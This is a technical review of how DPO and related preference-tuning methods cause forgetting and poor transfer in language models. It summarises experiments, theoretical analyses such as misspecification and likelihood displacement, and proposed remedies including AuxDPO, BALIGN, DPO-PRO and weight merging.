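In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) compared forgetting after DPO with forgetting after SFT across 28 benchmarks. Starting from seven instruction-tuned models with 4 to 80 billion parameters, they tuned them on legal or medical data. They defined forgetting as any harmful drift from the original model and measured it as a relative change in score.

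Negative numbers are losses relative to the starting score, so a fall from 80% to 76% counts as −5%, as does a fall from 20% to 19%. The measure does not correct for guessing. It also covers more than accuracy, including whether the model refuses unsafe requests, cites sources correctly, keeps to a required format, and writes answers as long as before. Shorter answers therefore count as forgetting, even though some users would welcome them.

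On this measure, SFT averaged −12.7% and DPO about −2.5%. The original runs used different data and learning rates for the two algorithms, so Thede and colleagues repeated the DPO training with the same amount of data, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size as SFT, which hardly changed the result. The two algorithms still learned from different answers, and short SFT answers could account for some of the lost length and formatting. But Geng and colleagues also found much larger losses from SFT in their weak-data experiment, which used the same preferred answers for both. GRPO averaged about −4% in a preliminary test.

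In the legal experiments, general knowledge largely held up after DPO, and the Llama models' reasoning scores fell by only 1.2%. Accuracy in other languages fell by about 9%, and the Llama models' refusal of unsafe requests by 7.1%. The team counts WinoGrande and HellaSwag as tests of robustness to a change of domain, but this report classes them as transfer tests. The team tested robustness to wording with reworded questions from MMLU-Pro and GSM8K, and did not report this among the areas with the strongest effects.

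Thede and colleagues also checked that the models had learned from tuning. The next table covers the three models with up to 8 billion parameters. LegalBench scores are relative changes in accuracy, and AskDocs scores are the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o mini preferred the tuned model's medical advice to the original model's.

| Model | LegalBench, DPO | LegalBench, SFT | AskDocs, DPO | AskDocs, SFT |
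|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +5.80 | +3.21 | 79.2 | 35.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +3.16 | +1.18 | 78.2 | 13.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +15.35 | +9.55 | 88.5 | 8.9 |

AskDocs is an in-domain test because its prompts are a held-out part of the medical preference data, but it measures a judge's preference rather than accuracy. LegalBench measures accuracy on the target subject, using questions from another source. On both, DPO gained more than SFT for all three models, while its average losses were about a fifth as large. More learning in the target domain therefore did not necessarily bring more forgetting when the algorithm also changed.

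### Forgetting by model size and by type of data

Thede and colleagues found no consistent relationship between model size and forgetting. The clearest exception was citation, where smaller models lost more. Losses in mathematics also occurred mostly in the small and medium models, mainly after SFT.

This comparison mixes the effect of size with that of model family. The small group contains a Qwen and a Gemma model, the medium group one model from each of the three families, and the large group only Qwen and Llama. The families gave very different results. After SFT on legal data, for example, knowledge scores fell by 11.3% for Gemma and 4.3% for Llama, and stayed stable for Qwen. Such differences could easily hide an effect of size. Comparing sizes within one family would leave only two or three models.

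To test whether specialised data causes more forgetting than general data, the team replaced their legal data with the same amount of general data from Tulu 3 and retrained the medium-sized models. Neither source was consistently better. The general data led to slightly larger losses in mathematics and reasoning but smaller losses on reworded questions. About 60% of the pairs in the legal preference mixture were also general, which weakened the contrast, but removing them gave mixed results too. Both comparisons combine SFT and DPO runs, so they are weaker evidence about preference tuning alone.

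### Whether LoRA protects old abilities

LoRA can change a model's behaviour drastically, even though it trains so few weights that developers often expect it to preserve existing abilities. The pretrained Mistral-7B's toxicity score fell from 1.26 to −9.38 with only a low-rank adapter. The *Deep Dive* study used adapters in every run, so it can't show whether full fine-tuning would have been better or worse.

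Feng and Yang compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, but only in-domain. After three epochs of SFT on the Quora questions, full fine-tuning reached 89.2% accuracy, while LoRA reached 85.7% with rank 4, 86.3% with rank 8 and 85.2% with rank 16. DPO raised the best LoRA model from 87.7% to 88.5%, still 1.6 points below the best fully tuned model. LoRA also had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy, which shows less overfitting to the training examples. This gap doesn't measure whether GPT-2 kept its other abilities, which the study didn't test.

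The comparison of ranks isn't fully controlled either. LoRA multiplies what it adds to the weights by α/r, where r is the rank and α is a constant, here 16. Raising the rank from 4 to 16 therefore cut the multiplier from 4 to 1. Feng and Yang attribute the poor result at rank 16 to parameters that received too few updates to become useful, but the smaller multiplier could also have slowed learning. The learning rate for LoRA was four times that for full fine-tuning, which is common practice but means that the two methods differed in more than the adapter.

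Thede and colleagues measured both in-domain performance and forgetting, though with SFT on legal data. Higher ranks improved the legal score but increased forgetting. Raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ had the same effect on Llama-3.1-8B at ranks 8, 16 and 32. For DPO, they varied the size of the change by blending the weights of the tuned Llama model with those of the original. A larger share of the tuned model in the blend improved performance on legal questions but increased forgetting.

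LoRA may therefore protect old abilities mainly by learning less. If full fine-tuning gained 15 points in-domain and lost 3 elsewhere, and LoRA gained 5 and lost 1, LoRA would look safer, but a shorter run of full fine-tuning might have done just as well. A fair test would compare the two at equal in-domain accuracy. None of these three studies does so for DPO. Gopalan and colleagues found that training more of the weights tended to help on both in-domain and transfer tests, which gives no reason to assume that LoRA would win.

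## Theory: why a gain on the training preferences may not transfer

A tuned model can rank its training pairs more accurately and still give worse answers. This has happened in some configurations tested so far and not in others, but most of the experiments weren't designed to find out why. Theorists have studied the question by solving DPO exactly on tiny problems, or by tracking how one update changes the probability of each answer. Their explanations have different implications for small models, and some don't involve model size.

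### The rewards a model can express

The DPO loss replaces an answer's reward with β log(π_θ/π_ref), called the implicit reward. Each setting of the model's weights determines an implicit reward, so DPO in effect chooses one reward from the set that the weights allow.

Gopalan and colleagues start from the limits of that set. Changing one weight in a real model changes the probabilities of many answers at once, so the model can't set the probability of every answer to every prompt independently. If it could, the set would contain every possible reward, and DPO could recover the true one from enough data. Instead, the true reward behind the preferences usually lies outside the set, which statisticians call misspecification.

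DPO then learns the nearest reward it can reach. For any two answers, the true reward implies a probability that people prefer the first, and the implicit reward implies another. The nearest reward minimises the KL divergence between these two probabilities, summed over all pairs and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. If the true reward is within reach, every divergence can be zero and the weights don't matter. Otherwise, fitting one pair better can mean fitting another worse, and the more frequent pair has more influence.

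### A worked example with three answers

Gopalan and colleagues illustrate this with one prompt and three possible answers, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single parameter, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where each answer has a probability of one third and the expected reward is 1. Raising θ makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely.

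The implicit rewards of answers 1, 2 and 3 are βθ, −βθ and 0, up to a shared constant. In the true order, answers 1 and 2 both beat answer 3. The model can't reproduce this order because βθ and −βθ can't both be positive. The table shows what each comparison requires.

| Comparison | True difference in reward | Share of labels favouring the better answer | Implicit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 2 over answer 1 | 1 | 73% | −2βθ |
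| Answer 2 over answer 3 | 2 | 88% | −βθ |
| Answer 1 over answer 3 | 1 | 73% | βθ |

The first two comparisons favour a negative θ, and the third favours a positive one. If every pair in the data compares answers 1 and 3, DPO sets βθ to 1. With β = 2, θ is 0.5 and the three answers have probabilities of about 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31. The best answer, answer 2, is now the least likely, and the expected reward has fallen from 1 to 0.88.

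θ can also move in the wrong direction when the data are less one-sided. With 50 comparisons of answers 1 and 3 and five of each other kind, Gopalan and colleagues obtained a θ of 0.40 and an expected reward of about 0.90. With ten comparisons of each kind, θ was −0.43 and the expected reward rose to 1.17. Setting the slope of the loss to zero shows that, when the other two kinds of comparison are equally common, θ moves in the wrong direction if more than about 65% of the pairs compare answers 1 and 3.

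An in-domain test would not reveal the problem. At a θ of 0.40, the model ranks answer 1 first, answer 3 second and answer 2 last. Judged by the true rewards, it orders 50 of the 60 training comparisons correctly, or 83%, but it would score 33% on a test with equal numbers of each comparison. The starting model, which has no preference, would score 50% on both by guessing. This trade-off is caused only by a change in which answers the test compares.

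The failure occurs even though the labels follow the true rewards and the optimiser finds the exact minimum. The calculation also assumes unlimited data in the stated proportions, so collecting more pairs in those proportions would not help. RLHF with an accurate reward model would set θ to roughly −1/(2β) whatever the counts, because it averages the reward over the model's own answers. With β = 1, that would raise the expected reward to about 1.2.

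### When the preferred answer loses probability

In the example, DPO raises the probability of answer 1, which most of the labels favour over answer 3. In practice, training often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answer. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied this effect, called likelihood displacement, in about the simplest setting possible in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They trained a model on a single prompt with a pair of one-token answers, such as "Yes" and "No", and repeated the experiment with ten different prompts. The table gives the preferred answer's average probability before DPO and at the point of its largest fall.

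| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 |

Limited capacity can't fully explain displacement, though earlier researchers had suggested it as the cause. The largest fall in the table is in Llama-3-8B, and a model with 8 billion parameters has ample capacity for one prompt and one token. The table also doesn't show that displacement grows with size, because the models come from different families.

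Razin and colleagues' explanation depends on how a model turns its internal state into probabilities. The model summarises the prompt as a list of numbers called the hidden vector, and each token in the vocabulary also has a vector. A token's score is the dot product of the two. A DPO update moves the hidden vector along the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, which raises the score of any token whose vector points the same way.

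Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. Suppose each token's vector is a single number, +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −1.5 for "Never". Training moves the hidden vector by an amount proportional to −1 − (−1.5), or +0.5. The scores then change in proportion to +0.5 for "Yes", −0.5 for "No" and −0.75 for "Never". "No" gains relative to "Never", which lowers the loss, but only the score for "Yes" rises. Real updates also change the token vectors, which can offset part of this effect, but "Yes" did gain probability when Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B on this pair.

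For longer answers, the team derived a similarity score from the same analysis. To compute it, they add up the hidden vectors the model computes along each answer, take the dot product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. They then trained the three models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The preferred answers lost the most probability in the highest-scoring sets and gained probability in the lowest-scoring ones. The number of characters or words that differed between the answers did not predict these changes.

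Displacement is harmless if the probability goes to another good answer. In training that preferred "Yes" to "No", much of the probability went to variants such as lower-case "yes". Razin and colleagues accept that displacement may often be harmless in general instruction tuning, since DPO frequently improves benchmark scores. But when they trained models to refuse unsafe requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals, so DPO lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another, and probability shifted to compliance.

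These refusal rates fell on the training prompts and fell similarly on held-out ones. Displacement can therefore reduce in-domain performance too, so it doesn't specifically explain trade-offs. It also helps explain how pairwise accuracy can rise without the generated answers improving. If DPO trains a model to prefer option B over option C on an exam question and both lose probability, the model ranks that pair better but may choose A or D.

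### Implicit rewards without a limit

Displacement concerns the direction of DPO's updates, but DPO also often has no point at which the updates should stop. In the three-answer example, 73% of the labels favour answer 1 over answer 3, so the best-fitting difference in reward is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Most preference datasets contain only one label for each pair, so the winning answer has 100% of the labels and the best-fitting difference is infinite.

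*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves that the loss keeps falling as the implicit rewards of the two answers in a pair move apart. The proof assumes a model with a separate parameter for each answer and a dataset in which no answer appears in two pairs. Beta affects how fast the difference grows but doesn't give it a finite limit. Exam questions make the problem worse because the correct option should win every comparison, so even with many labels per question, no finite difference would be the best fit.

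The loss reaches its minimum when every rejected answer has zero probability and every preferred answer has some probability above zero, however small. Nearly all the probability can therefore go to answers that never appear in the data. Fisch and colleagues analyse a simplified model that ignores word order. They show that when the preferred and rejected answers are the same length, training shifts probability from the preferred answer towards an answer that just repeats the word that most distinguishes the preferred answer from the rejected one.

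Developers stop training long before any probability reaches zero, so these results describe a tendency. They suggest that a lower DPO loss is a poor sign of a better model. In the Qwen3 sweep, Mahadik and colleagues chose the setting with the lowest loss on held-out pairs at each model size. The chosen settings had an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.50 on the static ones, roughly midway between the best setting and the worst. The loss also depends directly on beta, so this comparison may slightly understate how well it predicts model quality.

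### Answers that never appear in the pairs

The loss depends only on the probabilities of the answers in the pairs, so it can't directly penalise a change in the probability of any other answer. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove that DPO can fit the observed answers closely and still produce an arbitrarily bad model unless a "global coverage" condition holds. This condition limits how much more likely any permitted model can make an answer than the reference model does.

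Their proof also uses three answers, but the reference model gives only the first two. Suppose DPO produces a model whose implicit rewards for those two answers are both 0.1 too low. The difference between the rewards is still correct, so the loss is the same as for the ideal model. But with a beta of 0.1, each answer has only e^(−1), or 37%, of the probability it should have. The remaining 63% goes to the third answer, which the reference model never gives and which might be nonsense.

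RLHF limits this because it calculates the KL penalty on answers the model itself writes. If the model starts to give the third answer, the penalty rises. DPO has no such check because it compares the model with the reference model only on the answers in the dataset. Gopalan and colleagues object that the proof shows only that such a model can exist, and that it's unclear whether DPO would ever produce it.

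Language models normally give every answer some probability, so the coverage condition technically holds. But a particular long answer may have a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ or less, which makes the ceiling so high that the guarantee is useless in practice.

Song and colleagues also measured how far DPO models had moved from the reference model, using summaries of Reddit posts that the tuned models wrote themselves. The KL divergence was 45 for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 69 for one with 2.8 billion. A divergence of 45 means that the tuned model's typical summary was more than 10¹⁹ times as likely under that model as under the reference model, or about 2.3 times per token for a summary of the maximum length, 53 tokens. In this experiment, they didn't test whether either model had lost accuracy on other tasks.

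Training on two mediocre answers can raise the probability of a better answer that isn't in the data, because a model's weights affect many answers at once. Song and colleagues construct an example in which DPO does this while making both training answers less likely. Shared weights could also explain why tuning on chat preferences sometimes raises MMLU scores. Training also changes the model's answers to other questions, and whether those changes help depends on what the questions have in common.

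Good coverage is not enough either. In the example from Gopalan and colleagues, the starting model gives each of the three answers a probability of one third, which is the best possible coverage. Song and colleagues prove that global coverage is sufficient, but they assume that DPO has learned the rewards of the covered answers accurately. The two results don't conflict, because a model with one parameter can't learn those rewards accurately in the three-answer example.

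### How far the capacity argument reaches small models

The misspecification result applies to models with anywhere from 1 billion to a trillion parameters, because every language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a single prompt has about 16 billion possible two-token answers, twice the number of parameters in an 8-billion-parameter model. Small models have fewer parameters and so can express fewer rewards, but the result does not establish that they suffer more, or identify a size at which harm begins.

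In their proof, Gopalan and colleagues also approximate each log-probability as a linear function of the weights, which is accurate only when the weights barely move. They ensure this by assuming a large beta. The implicit rewards in the three-answer example are exactly linear, so its conclusion holds for any beta, but a transformer's implicit rewards are not linear. Most of the DPO experiments described earlier used betas of 0.1 or less, which allow the weights to move much further.

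The harm in the example is also smallest where the approximation works best. If all the pairs compare answers 1 and 3, the expected reward falls to 0.88 with a beta of 2, 0.97 with a beta of 10 and 0.997 with a beta of 100. The theory shows that DPO can move a model in the wrong direction, but it doesn't predict a large loss.

There are also very few training pairs compared with the number of possible answers. Llama-3.1-8B had more than 800,000 parameters for each of the roughly 9,600 questions in the MMLU-Pro training set, and even the rank-4 adapter in a single block of Llama-3.2-1B had about five per question. These counts don't prove that a model can fit every training pair, but they make it unlikely that it has too few parameters to do so. If it can fit them all, how often each pair appears no longer determines the result as it does in the example. The case is then closer to the one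 Fisch and colleagues analyse, in which the model has far more parameters than pairs and the implicit rewards grow without limit.

The direct evidence on capacity is mixed. Gopalan and colleagues saw gains from training more of the blocks, which fits the capacity explanation, but a model with fewer trainable weights may simply have learned less, and model size had no clear effect. Song and colleagues trained only the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, with no obvious harm. MMLU rose from 65.7% to 65.8%, and GSM8K fell from 74.9% to 73.6%, a drop of less than one unpaired standard error.

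### Limited capacity or too large an update

The main rival explanation is that preference tuning changes weights that other abilities also use, so a large enough update could damage those abilities whatever the model's size. The learning rate, beta and number of updates all affect how much the weights change. The table compares the two explanations' predictions.

| Change to the experiment | If limited capacity causes the loss | If too large an update causes the loss |
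|---|---|---|
| Use a larger model, with the same in-domain gain | The loss shrinks | The loss shrinks only if the larger model moves less |
| Lower the learning rate or shorten training | The loss and the in-domain gain shrink together | Most of the loss disappears before most of the gain does |
| Change how often each kind of pair appears, with the same amount of movement | The loss can become a gain | The loss stays about the same |
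| Train more of the weights, with the same in-domain gain | The loss shrinks | The loss shrinks only if the model moves less |

The Qwen3 sweep gives some support to the update-size explanation. At 4 billion parameters, changing only the learning rate and beta moved chat quality from well above the SFT model's level to below it, so capacity alone can't explain the difference. This evidence is limited because chat quality doesn't measure whether accuracy transfers.

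The two explanations can predict opposite effects of size. If capacity is the problem, the smallest models should lose most. In the Qwen3 sweep, the best learning rate for chat was 20 times as high at 0.6 billion parameters as at 4 billion and above. If that pattern also held for transfer losses, using a single rate chosen for the smallest model would make the larger models lose more.

The change in the best Qwen3 settings with UltraFeedback fits both accounts, because the mix of pairs and the number of updates changed together. To distinguish the two accounts, an experimenter would have to change the mix while keeping the KL divergence from the reference model, measured on the tuned model's own answers, about the same.

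A low learning rate does not protect against every problem described here. Razin and colleagues derive likelihood displacement for infinitely small steps, so it doesn't depend on any single update being too large. Taking smaller steps for longer could produce the same displacement. A shorter run would limit it, but the model would also learn less from the pairs.

Limited capacity and large updates may also combine to reduce reward. On the 60 comparisons in the three-answer example, IPO and DPOP moved θ in the same wrong direction as DPO, but to 0.10 rather than 0.40. The expected reward fell to 0.97, compared with 0.90 for DPO. When the comparisons were balanced, DPO raised the expected reward instead. Gopalan and colleagues designed AuxDPO to correct the direction without changing the data.

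## Trials of methods meant to reduce the loss

Researchers have tried to reduce these losses by changing the DPO objective, discarding some of the preference pairs, starting from a different checkpoint, and averaging weights after tuning. A remedy works if the tuned model keeps its in-domain gain and loses less on transfer tests. It should also do better than training less, which takes no extra work. Thede and colleagues found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting in SFT but also reduced the gain on legal questions. They did not test this with DPO.

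### A correction for each answer's reward

AuxDPO, which Gopalan and colleagues designed to deal with misspecification, gives each preference pair two extra trainable numbers, δ_w for the preferred answer and δ_l for the rejected one. If m is the quantity inside σ in the ordinary DPO loss, the AuxDPO loss over n pairs is

L = −(1/n) Σ log σ(m + δ_w − δ_l) + λ ‖ (1/2n) Σ [δ_w ∇log π_ref(y_w | x) + δ_l ∇log π_ref(y_l | x)] ‖²

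The gradient ∇log π_ref(y | x) gives how fast an answer's log-probability changes with each of the model's weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the corrections could fit every preference by themselves and the model would learn nothing. The penalty discourages any correction that would change the weights if RLHF used it as a reward. The remaining corrections represent the part of the true reward that the model can't express.

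In the earlier example with three answers, the gradients at the start are 1, −1 and 0, so the penalty is zero whenever answers 1 and 2 have the same correction. The true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. A correction of 1.5 for answers 1 and 2 leaves rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0, which the model can express exactly with θ = −0.5 when β = 1. Gopalan and colleagues obtained this value of θ both with balanced comparisons and with the one-sided data that misled DPO. The expected reward rose from 1 to 1.20 in both cases, whereas DPO gave 1.17 with the balanced data and 0.90 with the one-sided data.

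The next table compares the two methods on the language models by percentage change in pairwise accuracy from the untuned model. The transfer columns again come from separate models tuned on UltraFeedback.

| Model | Test | DPO, in-domain | AuxDPO, in-domain | DPO, transfer | AuxDPO, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | MMLU-Pro | +53.12 | +61.78 | +11.34 | +22.22 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MMLU-Pro | +39.58 | +45.83 | +6.25 | +12.52 |
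| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU-Pro | +57.14 | +63.26 | +8.16 | +14.28 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | RewardBench 2 | +55.10 | +65.31 | −8.16 | +18.36 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | RewardBench 2 | +77.21 | +86.37 | +14.11 | +43.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench 2 | +56.01 | +66.72 | +14.31 | +32.44 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 comparisons. If Llama-3.1-8B started at 49% on MMLU-Pro, as its scores suggest, AuxDPO raised its accuracy to 80% in-domain and 56% in transfer, three points above DPO on each test. The largest reversal was in Qwen3-0.6B's transfer result on RewardBench 2. If that model also started at 49%, DPO lowered its accuracy to 45%, while AuxDPO raised it to 58%.

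The difference was larger in the answers that Llama-3.1-8B wrote itself. Their accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 25.37% to 39.26% after tuning on UltraFeedback with AuxDPO, and to 27.06% with DPO. After in-domain tuning, it was 51.95% with AuxDPO and 46.60% with DPO. On UltraFeedback, AuxDPO raised accuracy in all ten listed subjects, while DPO lowered it in five. With AuxDPO, biology accuracy rose from 55.9% to 75.1%, almost as high as with DPO trained on MMLU-Pro itself. As with the in-domain gains, much of this improvement may come from better use of what the model already knew.

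AuxDPO therefore improved transfer without giving up in-domain accuracy, though the team did not show both in a single model.

### Whether the correction works as the theory describes

The constraint on the corrections is much tighter in a real model than in the example. In the example, one weight controls three answers, so a nonzero correction can satisfy the constraint. Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion weights, while the MMLU-Pro training pairs contain roughly 19,200 answers. Unless the gradients of those answers cancel exactly, only all-zero corrections satisfy the constraint. The theory avoids this problem because it includes every possible answer, not only those in the training data.

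For large models, Gopalan and colleagues apply the penalty to one small batch at a time and add a term that pushes the corrections away from zero. They also cap each correction at 1, so a pair's two corrections can together raise the quantity inside σ by up to 2. This would cut the pair's initial weight in the updates from 0.5 to 0.12. In practice, AuxDPO may therefore work partly by making smaller updates for some pairs. If smaller updates only mean less learning, they can't be the whole explanation, because the AuxDPO models also gained more in-domain. Comparing AuxDPO with DPO at several learning rates would help show how much of the benefit comes from smaller updates.

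Gopalan and colleagues also report that AuxDPO had a marked advantage when they trained only the last block or a rank-4 adapter, which fits the capacity explanation.

The extra numbers in AuxDPO take up almost no memory, but the reference model's gradients apparently take up a lot. When the team trained the 8-billion-parameter model on eight processors, six of them used 82.4 GiB of memory each with AuxDPO and 29.4 GiB with DPO. The other two used about 55 GiB each with AuxDPO and about 22 GiB with DPO. AuxDPO therefore used nearly three times as much memory in total, which could prevent someone from using it to tune a small model on a single processor.

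### Choosing pairs that disturb the model less

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, leave the DPO loss alone and discard most of the data. Their method, BALIGN, gives each pair three risk scores:

- The reference margin is the preferred answer's average log-probability per token minus the rejected answer's, under the reference model. Values far from zero in either direction count as risky.
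- The length difference is the number of tokens in the preferred answer minus the number in the rejected one. Again, large differences in either direction count as risky.
- Similarity measures how much vocabulary the prompt and preferred answer share with a sample of general benchmark data, giving more weight to rarer words. High similarity counts as risky.

BALIGN rescales each score to run from 0 to 1, adds them with an adjustable weight on similarity, and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest totals.

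The team tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the helpfulness or harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF, updating all the weights. The in-domain score was pairwise accuracy on about 2,300 held-out pairs. The transfer score was the average of MMLU, IFEval, ARC-Challenge, HumanEval and GSM8K. Unlike the AuxDPO experiment, this one measured the changes in both scores on the same tuned model.

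Each cell in the table gives the in-domain change followed by the transfer change, in percentage points. Selective DPO, an earlier method, keeps the pairs on which other DPO models have the lowest loss. It also used 5% of the data here.

| Model and pairs | All pairs | Random 5% | Selective DPO, 5% | BALIGN, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpful | +3.76, −5.35 | +3.16, −2.09 | +5.64, −5.18 | +4.61, −0.86 |
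| Qwen, helpful | +3.33, −2.31 | +1.92, −1.13 | +3.37, −2.19 | +3.39, −0.38 |
| Llama, harmless | +8.67, −5.42 | +7.00, −1.08 | +10.53, −5.41 | +10.82, −0.93 |
| Qwen, harmless | +8.06, −1.49 | +3.46, −0.70 | +8.91, −3.42 | +8.37, −0.13 |

DPO on all the pairs produced a trade-off in all four experiments. Llama trained on the helpfulness pairs gained 2.7 unpaired standard errors in-domain, but lost 8.6 points on GSM8K (more than five standard errors), 9.9 on IFEval and 2.6 on MMLU. Both starting models were already tuned for chat by their developers, so some of the loss on IFEval may come from undoing that tuning.

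BALIGN kept or improved the in-domain gain in every experiment and cut the average transfer loss to less than a point. The harmlessness gains are less impressive in absolute terms, because both models started below chance, at about 45%, and reached only 56% and 52%.

### Better pairs or less training

Much of BALIGN's reduction in transfer loss came from using fewer pairs. Training on a random 5% of the pairs achieved between 58% and 97% of that reduction. With three passes through the data in batches of 128, the full helpfulness set gives about 1,030 updates, compared with about 51 for a 5% subset.

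BALIGN's remaining advantage over random selection on the transfer tests ranged from 0.15 to 1.23 points, and the unpaired standard error of such a difference is about one point. The largest advantage, for Llama on the helpfulness pairs, comes mostly from nine more correct answers on HumanEval's 164 programming problems. The in-domain advantage is better established, especially on harmlessness, where BALIGN gained 3.8 and 4.9 points more than random selection.

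Less training can't explain everything, however, because a small set of badly chosen pairs can evidently cause a large loss. Selective DPO used the same number of pairs as BALIGN but lost about as much as DPO on the full data in three of the experiments, and more than twice as much in the fourth.

A separate experiment on Llama also suggests that the content of the pairs matters. The team divided the data into five equal groups by each risk score and trained a model on each group. The model trained on the pairs with the most extreme reference margins lost 3.48 points in transfer and gained 1.75 in-domain, whereas the model trained on the pairs with margins closest to zero lost 0.08 and gained 3.33. Length difference was less strongly related to transfer loss.

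The group most similar to the benchmarks lost 0.85 points and the least similar lost 0.95, contrary to the argument by Kim, Lian and colleagues that text resembling the benchmarks should interfere with general abilities. Similarity did predict the in-domain gain, which was 1.67 points for the most similar group and 3.80 for the least similar.

The selection takes little compute because it needs at most one pass of the reference model over the data, without training or gradients. DPO then runs on far fewer pairs. But the team chose the risk-score settings with a grid search on validation questions from the same benchmarks, and the best settings differed between the two models. A developer who had to repeat that search would need several training runs, and would know less about how well the method protects abilities that those benchmarks don't test.

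### Protection against wrong labels

Other variants of DPO guard against mislabelled pairs. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) introduces DPO-PRO, which assumes that the probabilities in the preference data may be slightly wrong. If q is the recorded probability that people prefer the first answer, DPO-PRO trains on the least favourable probability between q − √(ρq(1 − q)) and q + √(ρq(1 − q)), where ρ controls the width of the range and the range is limited to values from 0 to 1.

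For example, with q = 0.7 and ρ = 0.1, the range runs from about 0.56 to 0.84. If the model already favours the first answer, the loss uses 0.56, which discourages the model from becoming more confident. When q is 1, the range has no width and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO. DPO-PRO therefore changes nothing on pairs made from exam questions, where the correct option always wins, unless the developer softens the labels first.

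The team tested the method on Phi-3-mini, a model of about 3.8 billion parameters, using preference data from UltraFeedback. They mixed each recorded preference with its opposite, giving the opposite a share α. The table shows the percentage of the tuned model's answers that a reward model scored above the preferred answer in the data. DrDPO, an earlier variant, guards against errors in the prompts and answers as well as the labels.

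| Method | Clean labels | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.80 | 28.23 | 21.77 |
| DrDPO | 29.40 | 29.14 | 21.36 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.56 | 27.76 | 22.02 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.20 | 27.04 | 24.06 |

Kim, Verma and colleagues say that DPO-PRO beat the other methods at every noise level on this measure, but both DPO and DrDPO scored higher at α = 0.3. When GPT-4o mini judged the answers instead, DPO-PRO was ahead only at α = 0.6.

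When α is 0.6, a true preference of 90% becomes 42%, so most labels identify the wrong response as the preferred one. A model that responds less to these labels will do better, regardless of why it responds less. With clean labels, the more cautious setting of ρ scored 2.6 points lower than DPO.

A second experiment used Llama 3 8B to write reward functions for a public health programme. With clean labels, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and DPO-PRO won 35.3%. With noisier labels (α = 0.3), DPO fell to 45.0% and DPO-PRO rose to 63.9%. Noise should not raise a method's win rate by 29 points, so these figures may vary a lot between runs.

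Both experiments tested DPO-PRO only on the task used for training, so they can't show whether it reduces transfer losses. DPO-PRO adds negligible computation during training, but it needs a probability for each pair rather than a single label. In the public health experiment, getting these probabilities meant querying a judging model ten times per pair.

### Starting from other languages

A model may also transfer poorly because it has too few preference pairs for the new domain. In *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, Lin, Son and colleagues (2026) address this problem for languages with little preference data. Their method, MAML-DPO, is designed to find starting weights from which a short round of DPO works well in many languages.

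For each language in a batch, the method takes one trial DPO step on some of the pairs, then measures the loss on other pairs in the same language. It updates the original weights to lower the average loss after the trial step, whereas ordinary training on all the languages together would lower the loss before that step. After this stage, the developer runs normal DPO on the new language.

With only 100 preference pairs in the target language, the method improved win rates over the baselines by up to 33.4% in experiments on models with 270 million and 7 billion parameters. This supports the method as a way to learn more from a few pairs. But a higher win rate in Romanian, for instance, doesn't show whether the model kept its abilities in the languages it started with.

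Most of the extra work comes before the new language is involved. The developer needs preference data in several other languages, and each update requires a trial step and a second gradient calculation for every language in the batch. Lin and colleagues prove that the procedure converges, but only for simplified models whose rewards or log-probabilities depend linearly on fixed features of the text.

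### Averaging the weights before and after tuning

Model merging combines the weights from before and after tuning, without further training. The simplest version adds (1 − λ) times the old weights to λ times the new ones, where λ runs from 0 to 1. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* had already used this approach to recover accuracy. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, also examined calibration. They measured it with the expected calibration error, which is calculated by grouping answers by the model's confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, so 0 is ideal.

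The merged models combine pretrained models with the developers' finished chat models, so the differences between the two include the effects of supervised fine-tuning and everything else the developers did after pretraining. The table shows how accuracy and calibration error on MMLU-Pro changed from the pretrained models to the chat models, before any merging.

| Model | Accuracy, % | Calibration error |
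|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2 → 14.2 | 0.07 → 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9 → 29.8 | 0.02 → 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4 → 39.8 | 0.02 → 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4 → 47.8 | 0.04 → 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7 → 28.1 | 0.06 → 0.33 |
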